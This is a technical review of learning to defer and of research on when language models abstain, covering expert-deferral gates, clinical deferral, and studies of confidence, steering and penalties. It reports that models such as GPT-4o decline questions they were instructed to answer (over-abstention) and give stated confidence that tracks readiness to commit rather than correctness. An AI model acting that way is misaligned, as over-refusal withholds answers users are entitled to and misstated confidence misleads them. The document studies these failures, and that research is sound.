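A trained gate of this kind helps only if the second model's errors are predictable. If they aren't, the gate can do no better than estimate the second model's average accuracy, which makes it equivalent to a confidence threshold. The gate can also overfit. When the specialist had been trained with 8% of the non-dog images, one of the gates did well on its training data but failed to generalize, even though it had only two small hidden layers.

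The second model can also adapt to the first. *Learning To Help* (Wu and Sarwate, 2024) keeps the first model fixed, as on an old device that can't be updated, and trains the gate together with the second model, the helper. The gate reads the input directly and can send a case to the helper before the first model runs. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, this gate was more accurate than confidence thresholds at the same rate of deferral, and training the helper as well as the gate mostly improved the results further. However, the first model was equivalent to a linear classifier and was trained for only one pass over the data, so its confidence was a weak baseline.

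### Why adding experts can make the system worse

With several experts, the ideal gate finds the expert most likely to be right and compares that expert with the model. Adding an expert can't hurt the ideal gate, because it can ignore that expert. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extended both the softmax and one-versus-all losses to this setting by giving each expert an output.

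In practice, adding experts can lower accuracy. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a system on ImageNet with simulated dog experts. Each expert was right 85% of the time on its own five breeds and 75% of the time on other dogs, and it guessed on everything else. As the researchers added experts, the classifier got worse, and eventually the whole system did too.

The cause is again the denominator. The softmax shares are the probabilities divided by $1+q$ with one expert, and by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies with several. In this example, the two labels are again at 0.7 and 0.3, and each expert is right 80% of the time.

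| Number of experts | Share of the better label | Share of the other label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The better label still scores higher, but a network trained on limited data can more easily confuse the two. This happens even when consulting the expert carries no penalty, so the remedies for penalized deferral don't solve it.

Liu and colleagues first considered counting only the expert with the highest current score. But the loss then jumps whenever the top score passes from an expert who was right on a training case to one who was wrong, which disrupts training by small steps. Their method, PiCCE, counts only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right on that case. It therefore counts the leading expert on every case that expert gets right, and counts others only where the leading expert fails. The divisor then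 never exceeds 2, so the difference between the labels in the example stays at 0.20 or more with any number of experts. Liu and colleagues prove that the method is consistent and report better results with both simulated and real experts.

### Experts who are biased, change over time or label few cases

The gate learns about the expert from a record of past answers, which is often small. Mozannar and Sontag tested this case with CIFAR10H, a set of crowdworkers' labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their training data was half of these images plus the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which had correct labels but no human answers. They trained a separate model on the 5,000 images with human answers to predict when the human would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the missing records.

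| Method | System accuracy | Share the model answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss with filled-in records | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Comparison of two confidence estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The simulated human, who answered at random in proportion to the crowdworkers' labels, was 95.2% accurate alone. The joint loss achieved higher accuracy with half of the human's work, but it asked the human more than twice as often as comparing confidence estimates did. If each query to the human is weighted at more than about 4% of an error, comparing confidence estimates has the lower total loss.

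A good expert makes the data shortage worse in one respect, because there are fewer mistakes to learn from. At 95.2% accuracy, the 5,000 human answers contain only about 240 errors. Mozannar and Sontag's bound on the loss of a jointly trained system includes a term that depends on the number of expert errors, and they conclude that learning to defer takes more data than learning to reject.

Deferring to an unbiased expert can make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets, using a simulated expert who was 90% accurate whether or not a tweet was in African-American English. They measured discrimination as the difference between the two groups in the share of harmless tweets flagged as hateful or offensive. It was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert alone, but 0.449 for the two together when the gate compared confidence estimates. This can happen if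 the gate mostly sends the expert harmless tweets from one group and leaves the other group's with the classifier. Their own loss did not do significantly better than comparing confidence estimates.

Experts also change. Suppose a doctor was right on 95% of a certain kind of case when the gate was learning, but is right on only 80% at the end of a long shift. If the model is right on 85%, the gate should stop deferring these cases, but a gate that sees only the scan cannot detect the drop in the doctor's accuracy. This can happen even if the model stays perfectly calibrated. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a changing pool of experts, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites a 2026 method for time series whose behaviour shifts and a 2025 method for missing expert answers.

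### Deferral to clinicians

The best-known clinical study is of CoDoC, a gate that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC uses the AI system's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis from each past case, but not the image, to learn at which scores the clinicians do better than the AI. On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the standard procedure of two readers and an arbitrator, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

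CoDoC's gate uses only the AI's score as input on a new case, but the clinicians' record determines which scores lead to deferral, so the gate isn't simply a threshold on the AI's confidence. The study's main limitation is that it used past decisions, and clinicians may read cases differently when they know they are seeing only those an AI system deferred.

In their audits of patient records, Chatrath and colleagues assumed the same 90% success rate for clinicians on every case, so the study can't show whether a gate that also judged the clinicians would do better. The assumption also accounts for much of the benefit. With GPT-5.4's accuracy and rate of review, even a gate that picked audits at random would raise reliability from 72.8% to 79.5%. If the agent's hard cases were also hard for people, and clinicians were right on only 80% of the audits they received, reliability would be 3.9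 percentage points lower than the method estimates.

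## Evidence that internal confidence drives language models' abstention

A language model can decline a question without a purpose-built gate. When the prompt allows abstention, the model declines some questions and answers others, and its own computation determines which. The model may apply a threshold to its confidence, like the ones engineers add externally, or it may respond to something else, such as how familiar the subject looks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, argue that the decision depends mostly on a confidence threshold.

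### One set of questions, four phases

The study used questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, and gave each one four answer options. For the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the options were the right name, two wrong names and "Golden Gate". The main experiment used 1,000 questions, and another 1,000 were used to calibrate confidence.

1. Forced choice: the model has to pick one of the four options. The researchers record the probability it gives to its choice, after temperature scaling. There is no abstention option yet, so this measure of confidence can't be a by-product of a decision to abstain.
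2. Free abstention: a fifth option lets the model decline, and the prompt gives no threshold.
3. Steering: the researchers change the model's internal activations as it decides, to see whether abstention changes too.
4. Instructed threshold: the prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a given percentage, which goes from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

The main results are for GPT-4o. The researchers ran the same phases on Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, except for steering, which they tried only on Gemma. Steering requires access to a model's activations.

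Kumaran and colleagues explain the results with a two-stage account. The model first forms a confidence $C$ in its best answer, then compares it with a threshold $T$:

$$P(\text{abstain})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{T-C}{\tau}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The "policy temperature" $\tau$ sets how gradually the model switches from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. With a threshold of 77% and a policy temperature of 20 points, the model abstains half the time at 77% confidence, 73% of the time at 57% and 27% of the time at 97%. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the rule becomes an ordinary hard threshold. Steering is meant to change the confidence $C$, and the instructions are meant to change the threshold $T$. The account covers only what the model computes, not which parts of the network do it.

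### How well confidence predicts GPT-4o's abstentions

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When a fifth option let it decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

To find out what drove these choices, the researchers tried to predict each abstention from confidence in the forced-choice phase, the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, and how closely Wikipedia text matched it. They measured the fit with pseudo-R², which is 0 if a predictor does no better than the overall abstention rate and 1 if it predicts every case with certainty. Pseudo-R² was 0.106 for confidence, 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for wording and topic, and 0.005 for the Wikipedia match.

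Confidence was by far the best of these predictors, but 0.106 is low, and combining all the predictors raised the figure only to 0.139. The other predictors were also weak. The Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of the questions, which then counted as having no match, and the summary of wording and topic kept only 23% of the variation in the original measurements. Confidence's advantage over them therefore doesn't rule out subtler influences, such as whether a name in the question looks familiar.

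The prompt also complicates the interpretation. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Some abstentions may therefore reflect a judgement that all four options were wrong, rather than uncertainty about which one was right.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's implicit threshold at about 77%, but the coefficients they report for their confidence-only model imply 56%. The true value is probably in between. Calibrated confidence should average close to the accuracy of 63.7%, and GPT-4o abstained slightly more often than it answered, so the threshold should be a little above that average, at around 70%.

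### A direct threshold would probably have done better

If GPT-4o applied a sharp threshold to this confidence score, its accuracy on the questions it answered should match what an external threshold would achieve. The study doesn't report that comparison, but it can be estimated from AUROC. The main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o, while a supplementary table gives 0.746 for the 1,000 test questions. The lower figure is more consistent with the reported spread of confidence values. The other three models show similar gaps, so the two sets of figures probably come from different calculations.

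The last column below uses the lower figures and assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Share declined | Accuracy on the rest | Estimate for a direct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 86% |
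| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 78% |

The paper reports accuracy on the remaining questions as 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen. Neither figure follows from the paper's own percentages of right and wrong answers, so the table uses those percentages instead.

All four models became more accurate when they could abstain, but a direct threshold would probably have improved their accuracy more. For GPT-4o the difference is about 13 percentage points, well beyond the sampling error of about 4 points on 434 answers. With an AUROC of 0.90, the estimated accuracy under a direct threshold would be 94%, and the difference would be larger.

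Most of GPT-4o's shortfall comes from its gradual switch between declining and answering, which means it answers some questions at low confidence and declines others at high confidence. If GPT-4o had followed the fitted curve exactly, its accuracy would have been roughly 72%, close to the observed 69.1%. Random sampling doesn't explain the gradual switch, because GPT-4o was set to give its most probable response every time. Something other than the measured confidence was affecting the decisions, and it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

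### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstention

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other. To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. They built the pattern for Gemma as follows:

1. Take questions that Gemma answered correctly with the abstention option available, and record its activations at the last token of the prompt.
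2. For each question, subtract the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer. This difference is the margin.
3. Choose 25 questions from the 75 with the largest margins and 25 from the 75 with the smallest, balanced by which option Gemma chose.
4. Subtract the average activations of the small-margin group from those of the large-margin group.

Adding the result should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. The researchers tried both on 500 other questions, at several strengths and one layer at a time. The abstention rate was about 28% without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40 of the network's 62, it was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

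This is strong evidence that the pattern affects abstention. Whether the pattern represents confidence is less clear, because the margin used to build it includes the probability of abstaining. On average, the best answer had a probability of 0.64 and abstention 0.12 in the large-margin group, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 in the small-margin group. Abstention therefore accounts for about 30% of the difference in margin between the groups, and Gemma was on average close to abstaining in the small-margin group. A pattern that separates near-abstentions from clear answers could change the abstention rate even if it carried no information about the chance of being right.

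The researchers chose activations from this phase so that steering would act on the representations the model uses when it decides whether to abstain. They then tried to separate the two stages of their account with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through particular intermediate variables. The two variables were the shift in confidence from abstaining to answering and the change in the rule, meaning how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. They attributed 67.1% of the steering effect to the shift in confidence and 26.2% to the change in the rule. The remaining direct effect was 39% on the same scale, so the three figures total 132% and aren't shares of a whole. The researchers note that effects need not add up in this kind of regression.

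A more serious problem is that the confidence variable is exactly the change in the margin. Gemma gave its most probable response, so it abstained whenever the margin was negative. Anything that makes Gemma switch from answering to abstaining must therefore move the margin below zero, whether it lowers confidence or promotes abstention directly. The 67.1% is consistent with either explanation.

For example, suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.40, the other answers 0.30 in total and abstention 0.30. An intervention that only promotes abstention might raise its probability to 0.54. The best answer would keep its 57% share of the probability given to actual answers, but its own probability would fall to 0.26 because the total must be 1. That fall could be mistaken for a loss of confidence. Measuring confidence over the four answers alone would help distinguish a real loss of confidence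 from a direct effect on abstention. The researchers did this when comparing confidence across phases, but not in the mediation analysis.

Steering also changed how often Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. When Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%. A threshold applied directly to confidence would reach an estimated 68% accuracy while answering the same 33.5% share. These results are consistent with steering making Gemma more likely to abstain in general, but also with it lowering confidence on every question by a similar amount.

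A later experiment avoids part of the problem by using activations recorded before any mention of abstaining. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) took from these activations a pattern linked to Gemma 4's stated confidence. Steering the model with this pattern also changed how often it abstained.

### Changing the threshold by instruction

The prompt in the last phase instructed the model to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right. The model was to give its answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise to output "5" to request advice from an all-knowing model. This is technically deferral, although no such model took over.

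Models abstained more often when the instructed threshold was higher and less often when their confidence, measured in the forced-choice phase, was higher. In the table, the weight is the number of points of threshold that one point of confidence offsets. The last column gives the threshold at which a model with 80% confidence is as likely to answer as to abstain. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a weight of 1 and a threshold of 80% in the last column.

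| Model | Pseudo-R², threshold only | Pseudo-R², with confidence | Weight of confidence | Switching point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.241 | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.342 | 0.368 | 0.66 | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.092 | 0.128 | 1.05 | 75.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 0.111 | 0.207 | 1.49 | 67.1% |

Adding confidence more than doubled the fit for GPT-4o but added little for Gemma, because the instruction had a much larger effect for that model. GPT-4o was also too cautious. At 80% confidence, it declined half the time when told to answer only above 46%. DeepSeek seems to follow the instruction most closely, but its figure leaves out the effect of difficulty, so it applies to questions that GPT-4o never answers correctly. For a question of average difficulty, the same coefficients put DeepSeek's switching point, the threshold at which it declines half the time,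 at about 96%, so it answered too readily.

A user can therefore change a language model's gate through the prompt, without retraining, but the model doesn't apply the threshold the prompt states. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the stated threshold.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instructions mainly change the rule and leave confidence largely intact. The experiment can't establish this, because they measured confidence once, before giving any threshold, and used the same values throughout. Confidence measured after the instruction already reflected the threshold, and they interpret it as a result of the decision rather than an input to it. That may be right, but then the experiment has no measurement of the confidence that the model supposedly compared with the threshold.

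Gemma's results also depended on the choice of prompt. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and picked the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. This choice favours finding an effect of the threshold, but not directly an effect of confidence. The difference in results also shows that rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's gate even when the prompt's meaning stays the same.

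The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions when free to do so. So few abstentions would have made the test weak, but a model that is often unsure and almost never abstains is important evidence about whether confidence drives abstention in general. The study supports the narrower claim that when models abstain, they tend to do so on questions where their confidence is lower.

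### Information beyond the confidence scores

The researchers also asked each model, in a separate prompt, how confident it was in its forced-choice answer. This stated confidence was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60 versus 0.63 to 0.75). But it improved the prediction of free abstention for all four models after accounting for token-probability confidence. For GPT-4o, adding it raised pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215 with the other predictors included.

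Gemma's activations contained information about later abstention that its token-probability and stated confidence did not. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the activations in the forced-choice phase, just before the model answered and with no abstention option in the prompt. The two confidence measures together predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.72. After accounting for both, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Difficulty, topic and the full set of answer probabilities explained almost none of this additional predictive power, and the researchers leave open what the extra information is.

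Gemma's gate depends on information that neither confidence score contains. This information doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of the right answer. A simple classifier trained on the same activations could tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, and what it detected beyond the two confidence scores didn't predict abstention. There is little sign that the extra information helps Gemma's gate catch errors, as researchers hoped such information would in trained gates for image classifiers.

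The extra information could be a richer form of confidence, as the researchers suggest, or a general tendency to decline certain kinds of question. Calling it confidence makes the two-stage account hard to refute, because any internal signal that predicts abstention could then count as confidence too. The account is easier to test if confidence means an estimate of the chance of being right. By that definition, confidence explains only part of Gemma's abstention.

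### Components and features that favour abstention

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce an abstention. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions, such as ones about a text that lacks the relevant fact. Before the model produced any text, they compared its highest score for an opening that signals abstention, such as "Unsure", with its highest score for any other opening. Which score was higher matched whether the model went on to abstain or answer in 97.6% of cases.

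The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, although it favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models had useful information about whether a question was answerable but often answered anyway.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues added an adjustable parameter to each attention head and each MLP layer, the two main kinds of component in these networks. They tuned these parameters to make the model more inclined to answer answerable questions and abstain on the others. They then applied pressure to increase every parameter, and separately to decrease every parameter. They counted a component as important if its parameter resisted this pressure, which was true of a median of 5.2% of components.

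Components that favour answering tended to come early in the network, while those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold barely reduced how many unanswerable questions the models answered. A small classifier trained on the activations of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did. Some of that gain may come from a better cut-off, since the models' own preference switches at a difference of zero. As with GPT-4o, a gate built from signals inside or alongside the model could do better than the model's own gate.

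These findings are about whether a question has an answer, whereas every SimpleQA question had one and the uncertainty was about which option was right. A model could have good internal signals for one kind of uncertainty and poor signals for the other.

According to another account, from 2025, models abstain by default, and features that respond to a familiar person or thing suppress that default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting false answers as failures of suppression. For example, a model might recognize the name of the Frank Rosenblatt Award and so attempt an answer without knowing who won it in 2010. Such a gate would respond to familiarity with the subject, which often accompanies confidence in the answer but isn't the same thing. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test familiarity directly. Their Wikipedia score measures only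 how well a search result matches the question.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also gives a reason for caution about steering experiments. It breaks down the activation pattern for refusing to answer into features from a dictionary of 32,768. Only one of these features promotes the opening word of the refusal, typically "As", and the pattern's causal effect comes through that word. The search found no matching feature for wrong answers, where the strongest features concern topic and phrasing. The dictionary came from the base version of the model rather than the instruction-tuned version under study, so it may have missed some features. But if the result holds more widely, steering can change abstention by making the first word of a refusal more likely, without changing any internal estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

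Researchers could investigate whether Gemma's steering pattern represents confidence by comparing it with patterns built from different reasons for abstaining. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate patterns for ambiguous questions, gaps in the model's knowledge and safety concerns. If Gemma's pattern resembled the one for gaps in knowledge much more than the other two, that would strengthen the case for confidence. If it resembled all three about equally, it would look more like a general pattern for declining.

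## When stated confidence and action come apart

A language model that abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold should abstain more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. Abstention rates hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that confidence drives abstention.

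### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

The prompt in their evaluation, RiskEval, gives the model the scoring rules: a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses the stated penalty, and "ABSTAIN" earns nothing. The model is then asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. Under these rules, it should answer only above 9% confidence when the penalty is 0.1, above 91% when it is 10, and above 99% when it is 100. The prompt doesn't include these thresholds.

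Wang and colleagues measure policy consistency, the share of questions on which the model does what the formula prescribes for its stated confidence. At a penalty of 10, a model that answers after stating 70% confidence is inconsistent, while one that answers after stating 95% is consistent even if its answer is wrong.

The clearest failure was on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 67.5%, which was reasonably well calibrated, with an average error of about 9 percentage points. But its policy consistency was only 0.5%, because it answered nearly every question even though its stated confidence nearly always implied that it should abstain.

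Stated confidence didn't fall as the penalty rose, and it shouldn't have, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

Wang and colleagues also told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low. Abstention rates stayed almost the same. The instruction still didn't give the threshold, and the prompt still asked for a best answer, which may have favoured answering.

### Applying the rule from outside

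The researchers then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence, ignoring the model's own decisions. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Normalized utility is the average score divided by one plus the penalty, which keeps the largest penalties from dominating the average.

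| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized utility, model decides | Normalized utility, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The outside rule raised the scores of all ten models, and GPT-5-nano gained the most. However, always replying "ABSTAIN" would have scored zero, which is higher than any model scored with or without the rule. GPT-5-nano probably came close to zero because its stated confidence was rarely high enough for the rule to allow an answer.

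No gate could have scored much above zero on this test. At a penalty of 10, a model that is right on 40% of questions would score only 0.036 even with a perfect gate. But good confidence estimates would have kept the models from falling far below zero, so the low scores reflect poor confidence estimates as well as poor gating. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, a score of −0.462 means that the rule still released wrong answers to roughly half of the questions, because the model had stated very high confidence in those answers. The same model had the highest policy consistency of the ten, because answering everything counts as consistent when a model is this overconfident.

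On GPQA Diamond, where stated confidence was better, the rule raised three models' scores slightly above zero, to at most 0.007. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score at the high penalties, from 0.005 to 0.002. The model was right about 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 81%, so the rule withheld nearly all of its answers.

### What stated confidence predicts

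Stated confidence could be a poor guide to correctness and still reflect whatever determines the model's decision. Kumaran, in the later single-author study, tested which of the two it predicts better. The main experiment used four models without step-by-step reasoning and two multiple-choice tests, for eight combinations in all:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A separate prompt shows the model its answer and asks how likely it is to be right, either on a scale of ten labelled levels or as a number from 0 to 100.
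3. Another prompt shows the answer again and asks the model to commit to it, so that a fictitious user sees it, or to abstain.

The first two steps don't mention abstaining, so the model can't adjust its confidence to fit a decision it has already given. Kumaran then compares two AUROCs for the same confidence score:

$$\text{decision–truth gap}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

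A confidence score can be tested on how well it separates the answers a model withholds from those it commits to, and on how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. If the results are 0.75 and 0.60, the gap is +0.15, and the score is better at predicting whether the model will commit to an answer than whether the answer is right.

| Confidence score | AUROC for correctness, range | Median decision–truth gap |
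|---|---|---|
| Stated, labelled scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.018 |

The median for numerical confidence excludes Gemma 4's result on one test, where the model gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100.

The gap also appeared in four reasoning models on four tests, where it was positive in 15 of 16 model-test combinations, with a median of +0.16. Token probabilities are a weaker comparison for these models, because much of the uncertainty arises during the reasoning rather than at the final answer. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where both were available.

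The usual decision prompt warned that some questions had no correct option. Removing the warning reduced abstention, but the gap for stated confidence was still positive in nearly every combination.

### A commitment signal or a mistaken estimate

A positive gap can arise even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstained exactly when its stated confidence was below 50%. Stated confidence would then predict abstention perfectly. It would predict correctness less well, because even with a good estimate, some answers rated above 50% are wrong and some rated below 50% are right.

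Kumaran tested this explanation by using token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about its answer. A regression removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict, leaving a residual. If stated confidence were just this evidence plus noise in the report, the residual should predict neither outcome.

For confidence stated on the labelled scale, the part that token-probability confidence couldn't predict was informative about abstention in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64), but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance level. The part of token-probability confidence that stated confidence couldn't predict was informative about both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

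Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, independently of evidence that the answer is right. The residual analysis is strong evidence against the simplest threshold account, in which stated confidence and the decision share only evidence about correctness. It doesn't rule out a decision made by applying a threshold to a mistaken estimate of correctness.

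Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, and its token-probability confidence is always 60%. It states 80% confidence when the question contains a familiar name and 40% when it doesn't, and it abstains when its stated confidence is below 50%. Even after controlling for token probabilities, stated confidence predicts abstention perfectly but doesn't predict correctness. A commitment signal would produce the same pattern, but this model is just applying a threshold to a bad estimate. The part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain will predict abstention whenever noise in the estimate also affects the decision.

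Under either explanation, a stated confidence of 80% gives a user more information about whether the model will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right.

### The decision is partly predictable before the model is asked

Kumaran also recorded Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, before any prompt about abstaining, and trained simple classifiers on them. These classifiers predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The three confidence scores combined predicted abstention with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that the scores did not capture.

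At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears only once the model has an answer.

The activation patterns for the decision and for correctness were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.01), so an answer's position along one is little help in predicting its position along the other. Kumaran also found that answers formed two clusters along the decision pattern, one for those the model later committed to and one for those it withheld. This is weaker evidence, because a classifier trained to separate two groups tends to produce two clusters on its own training cases. The AUROC of 0.94 doesn't have this problem because it comes from held-out cases.

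In the steering experiment, Kumaran also tried to separate the two kinds of confidence by removing from the stated-confidence pattern whatever it shared with the token-probability pattern, and then doing the reverse. Steering with what remained of either pattern changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. Both kinds of confidence therefore seem to affect the gate, and neither effect depends entirely on the other.

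In Gemma 3 27B, the two patterns were too similar to separate, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 in the most relevant layer. Kumaran and colleagues steered this same model in the four-phase study. The overlap is another reason to doubt that their pattern represented confidence alone, although they extracted the pattern from a different point in the prompt.

### One sentence of doubt

A statement of confidence can also change a model's action even when it has no connection to the model's answer. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) studied reasoning models that could either answer a question themselves or call a tool, which is a form of deferral. They let each model reason about a question, cut the text just before the reasoning ended, and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then continued reasoning and made its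 choice. Since everything before the inserted sentence was identical, any systematic difference in the model's choices came from that sentence.

The main experiment tested nine open-weight models on up to 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, MuSiQue and StrategyQA. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from two passages, and StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers that take several unstated steps to reach.

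Sensitivity is the share of questions on which the model calls the tool after the doubtful sentence, minus the share on which it does so after the confident one. The median was 20.6 percentage points. Gemma4-E4B reached 66.5 points on MuSiQue, where it called the tool on 14.8% of questions when uninterrupted, 13.4% after the confident sentence and 79.9% after the doubtful one. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, had sensitivities between 53 and 70 points.

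Targeting measures whether the decisions change on the right questions. Saxena and Upadhyay first had each model try every question without a tool. A changed decision is well targeted if the model switches to the tool on a question it had failed, or to answering without the tool on a question it had solved. A median of 42% of changed decisions were well targeted.

That is not worse than chance, because changing decisions at random would be right less than half the time. About 72% of the changes were towards using the tool, and the models could solve most questions without it. The researchers therefore calculated the share of well-targeted changes to expect if the same number of changes had fallen on randomly chosen questions with the same starting decisions. The actual share minus the expected share is the targeting lift, which had a median of 2 points.

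Suppose a model answers all 100 questions when uninterrupted and gets 70 right. The table shows three ways it could respond to the doubtful sentence.

| Response to doubt | Switches to the tool | Switches on questions it failed | Well targeted | Expected at random | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Obeys at random | 40 | 12 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Obeys selectively | 40 | 24 | 60% | 30% | +30 points |

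The fully obedient model scores zero because it changes every decision that the sentence could change. It doesn't select among questions, so it can't do better than random selection.

A lift of zero isn't always a defect. Saxena and Upadhyay inserted both sentences on every question, so the sentences carried no information about whether the model needed help. If a reliable external estimate determined which sentence to insert, a model that always followed the sentence would delegate the right questions. Lift matters when the inserted signal is unreliable and the model has better information of its own.

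The models had some information about which questions they failed. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and test, uninterrupted models called the tool more often on questions they had failed than on questions they had solved, by a median of 5.6 points. A few models also responded selectively to the sentences. For example, Qwen3-4B had a lift of 18.8 points and a sensitivity of 14.0 on MuSiQue, but Gemma4-E2B did worse than random selection on the same test, with a lift of −7.9.

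Cutting and restarting the reasoning had almost no effect by itself, changing tool use by a median of 0.3 points. The neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at" also usually had little effect. But for Qwen3-32B on StrategyQA, it reduced tool use from 76.9% to 45.4%, below the 57.0% after the confident sentence. In that model, some of the effect may come from making the answer sound final.

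Saxena and Upadhyay never ran the tool calls, so they can't tell whether delegating would have improved the answers. They also offered a free tool that the prompt described as returning a correct answer. The open-weight models still answered 19% to 96% of questions themselves, and they had failed 11% to 45% of those questions without a tool.

### How confidence can matter while the stakes do not

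These findings are compatible if a model has a rule for abstaining but doesn't adjust it to the stakes. The four-phase study tested whether a model abstains on the questions where its confidence is lower. RiskEval varied the penalty for wrong answers, which changes how confident a model should be before it answers. A model with a fixed confidence cut-off of 30% would show a strong link between confidence and abstention, yet it would abstain equally often at every penalty. It would abstain too often when the penalty was 0.1 and answer far too often when it was 100.

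In the four-phase study, GPT-4o responded too weakly to the stated threshold and abstained too often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that the model abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer above 10% confidence. A random guess among the four options had a 25% chance of being right, so a model following the instruction would never have abstained.

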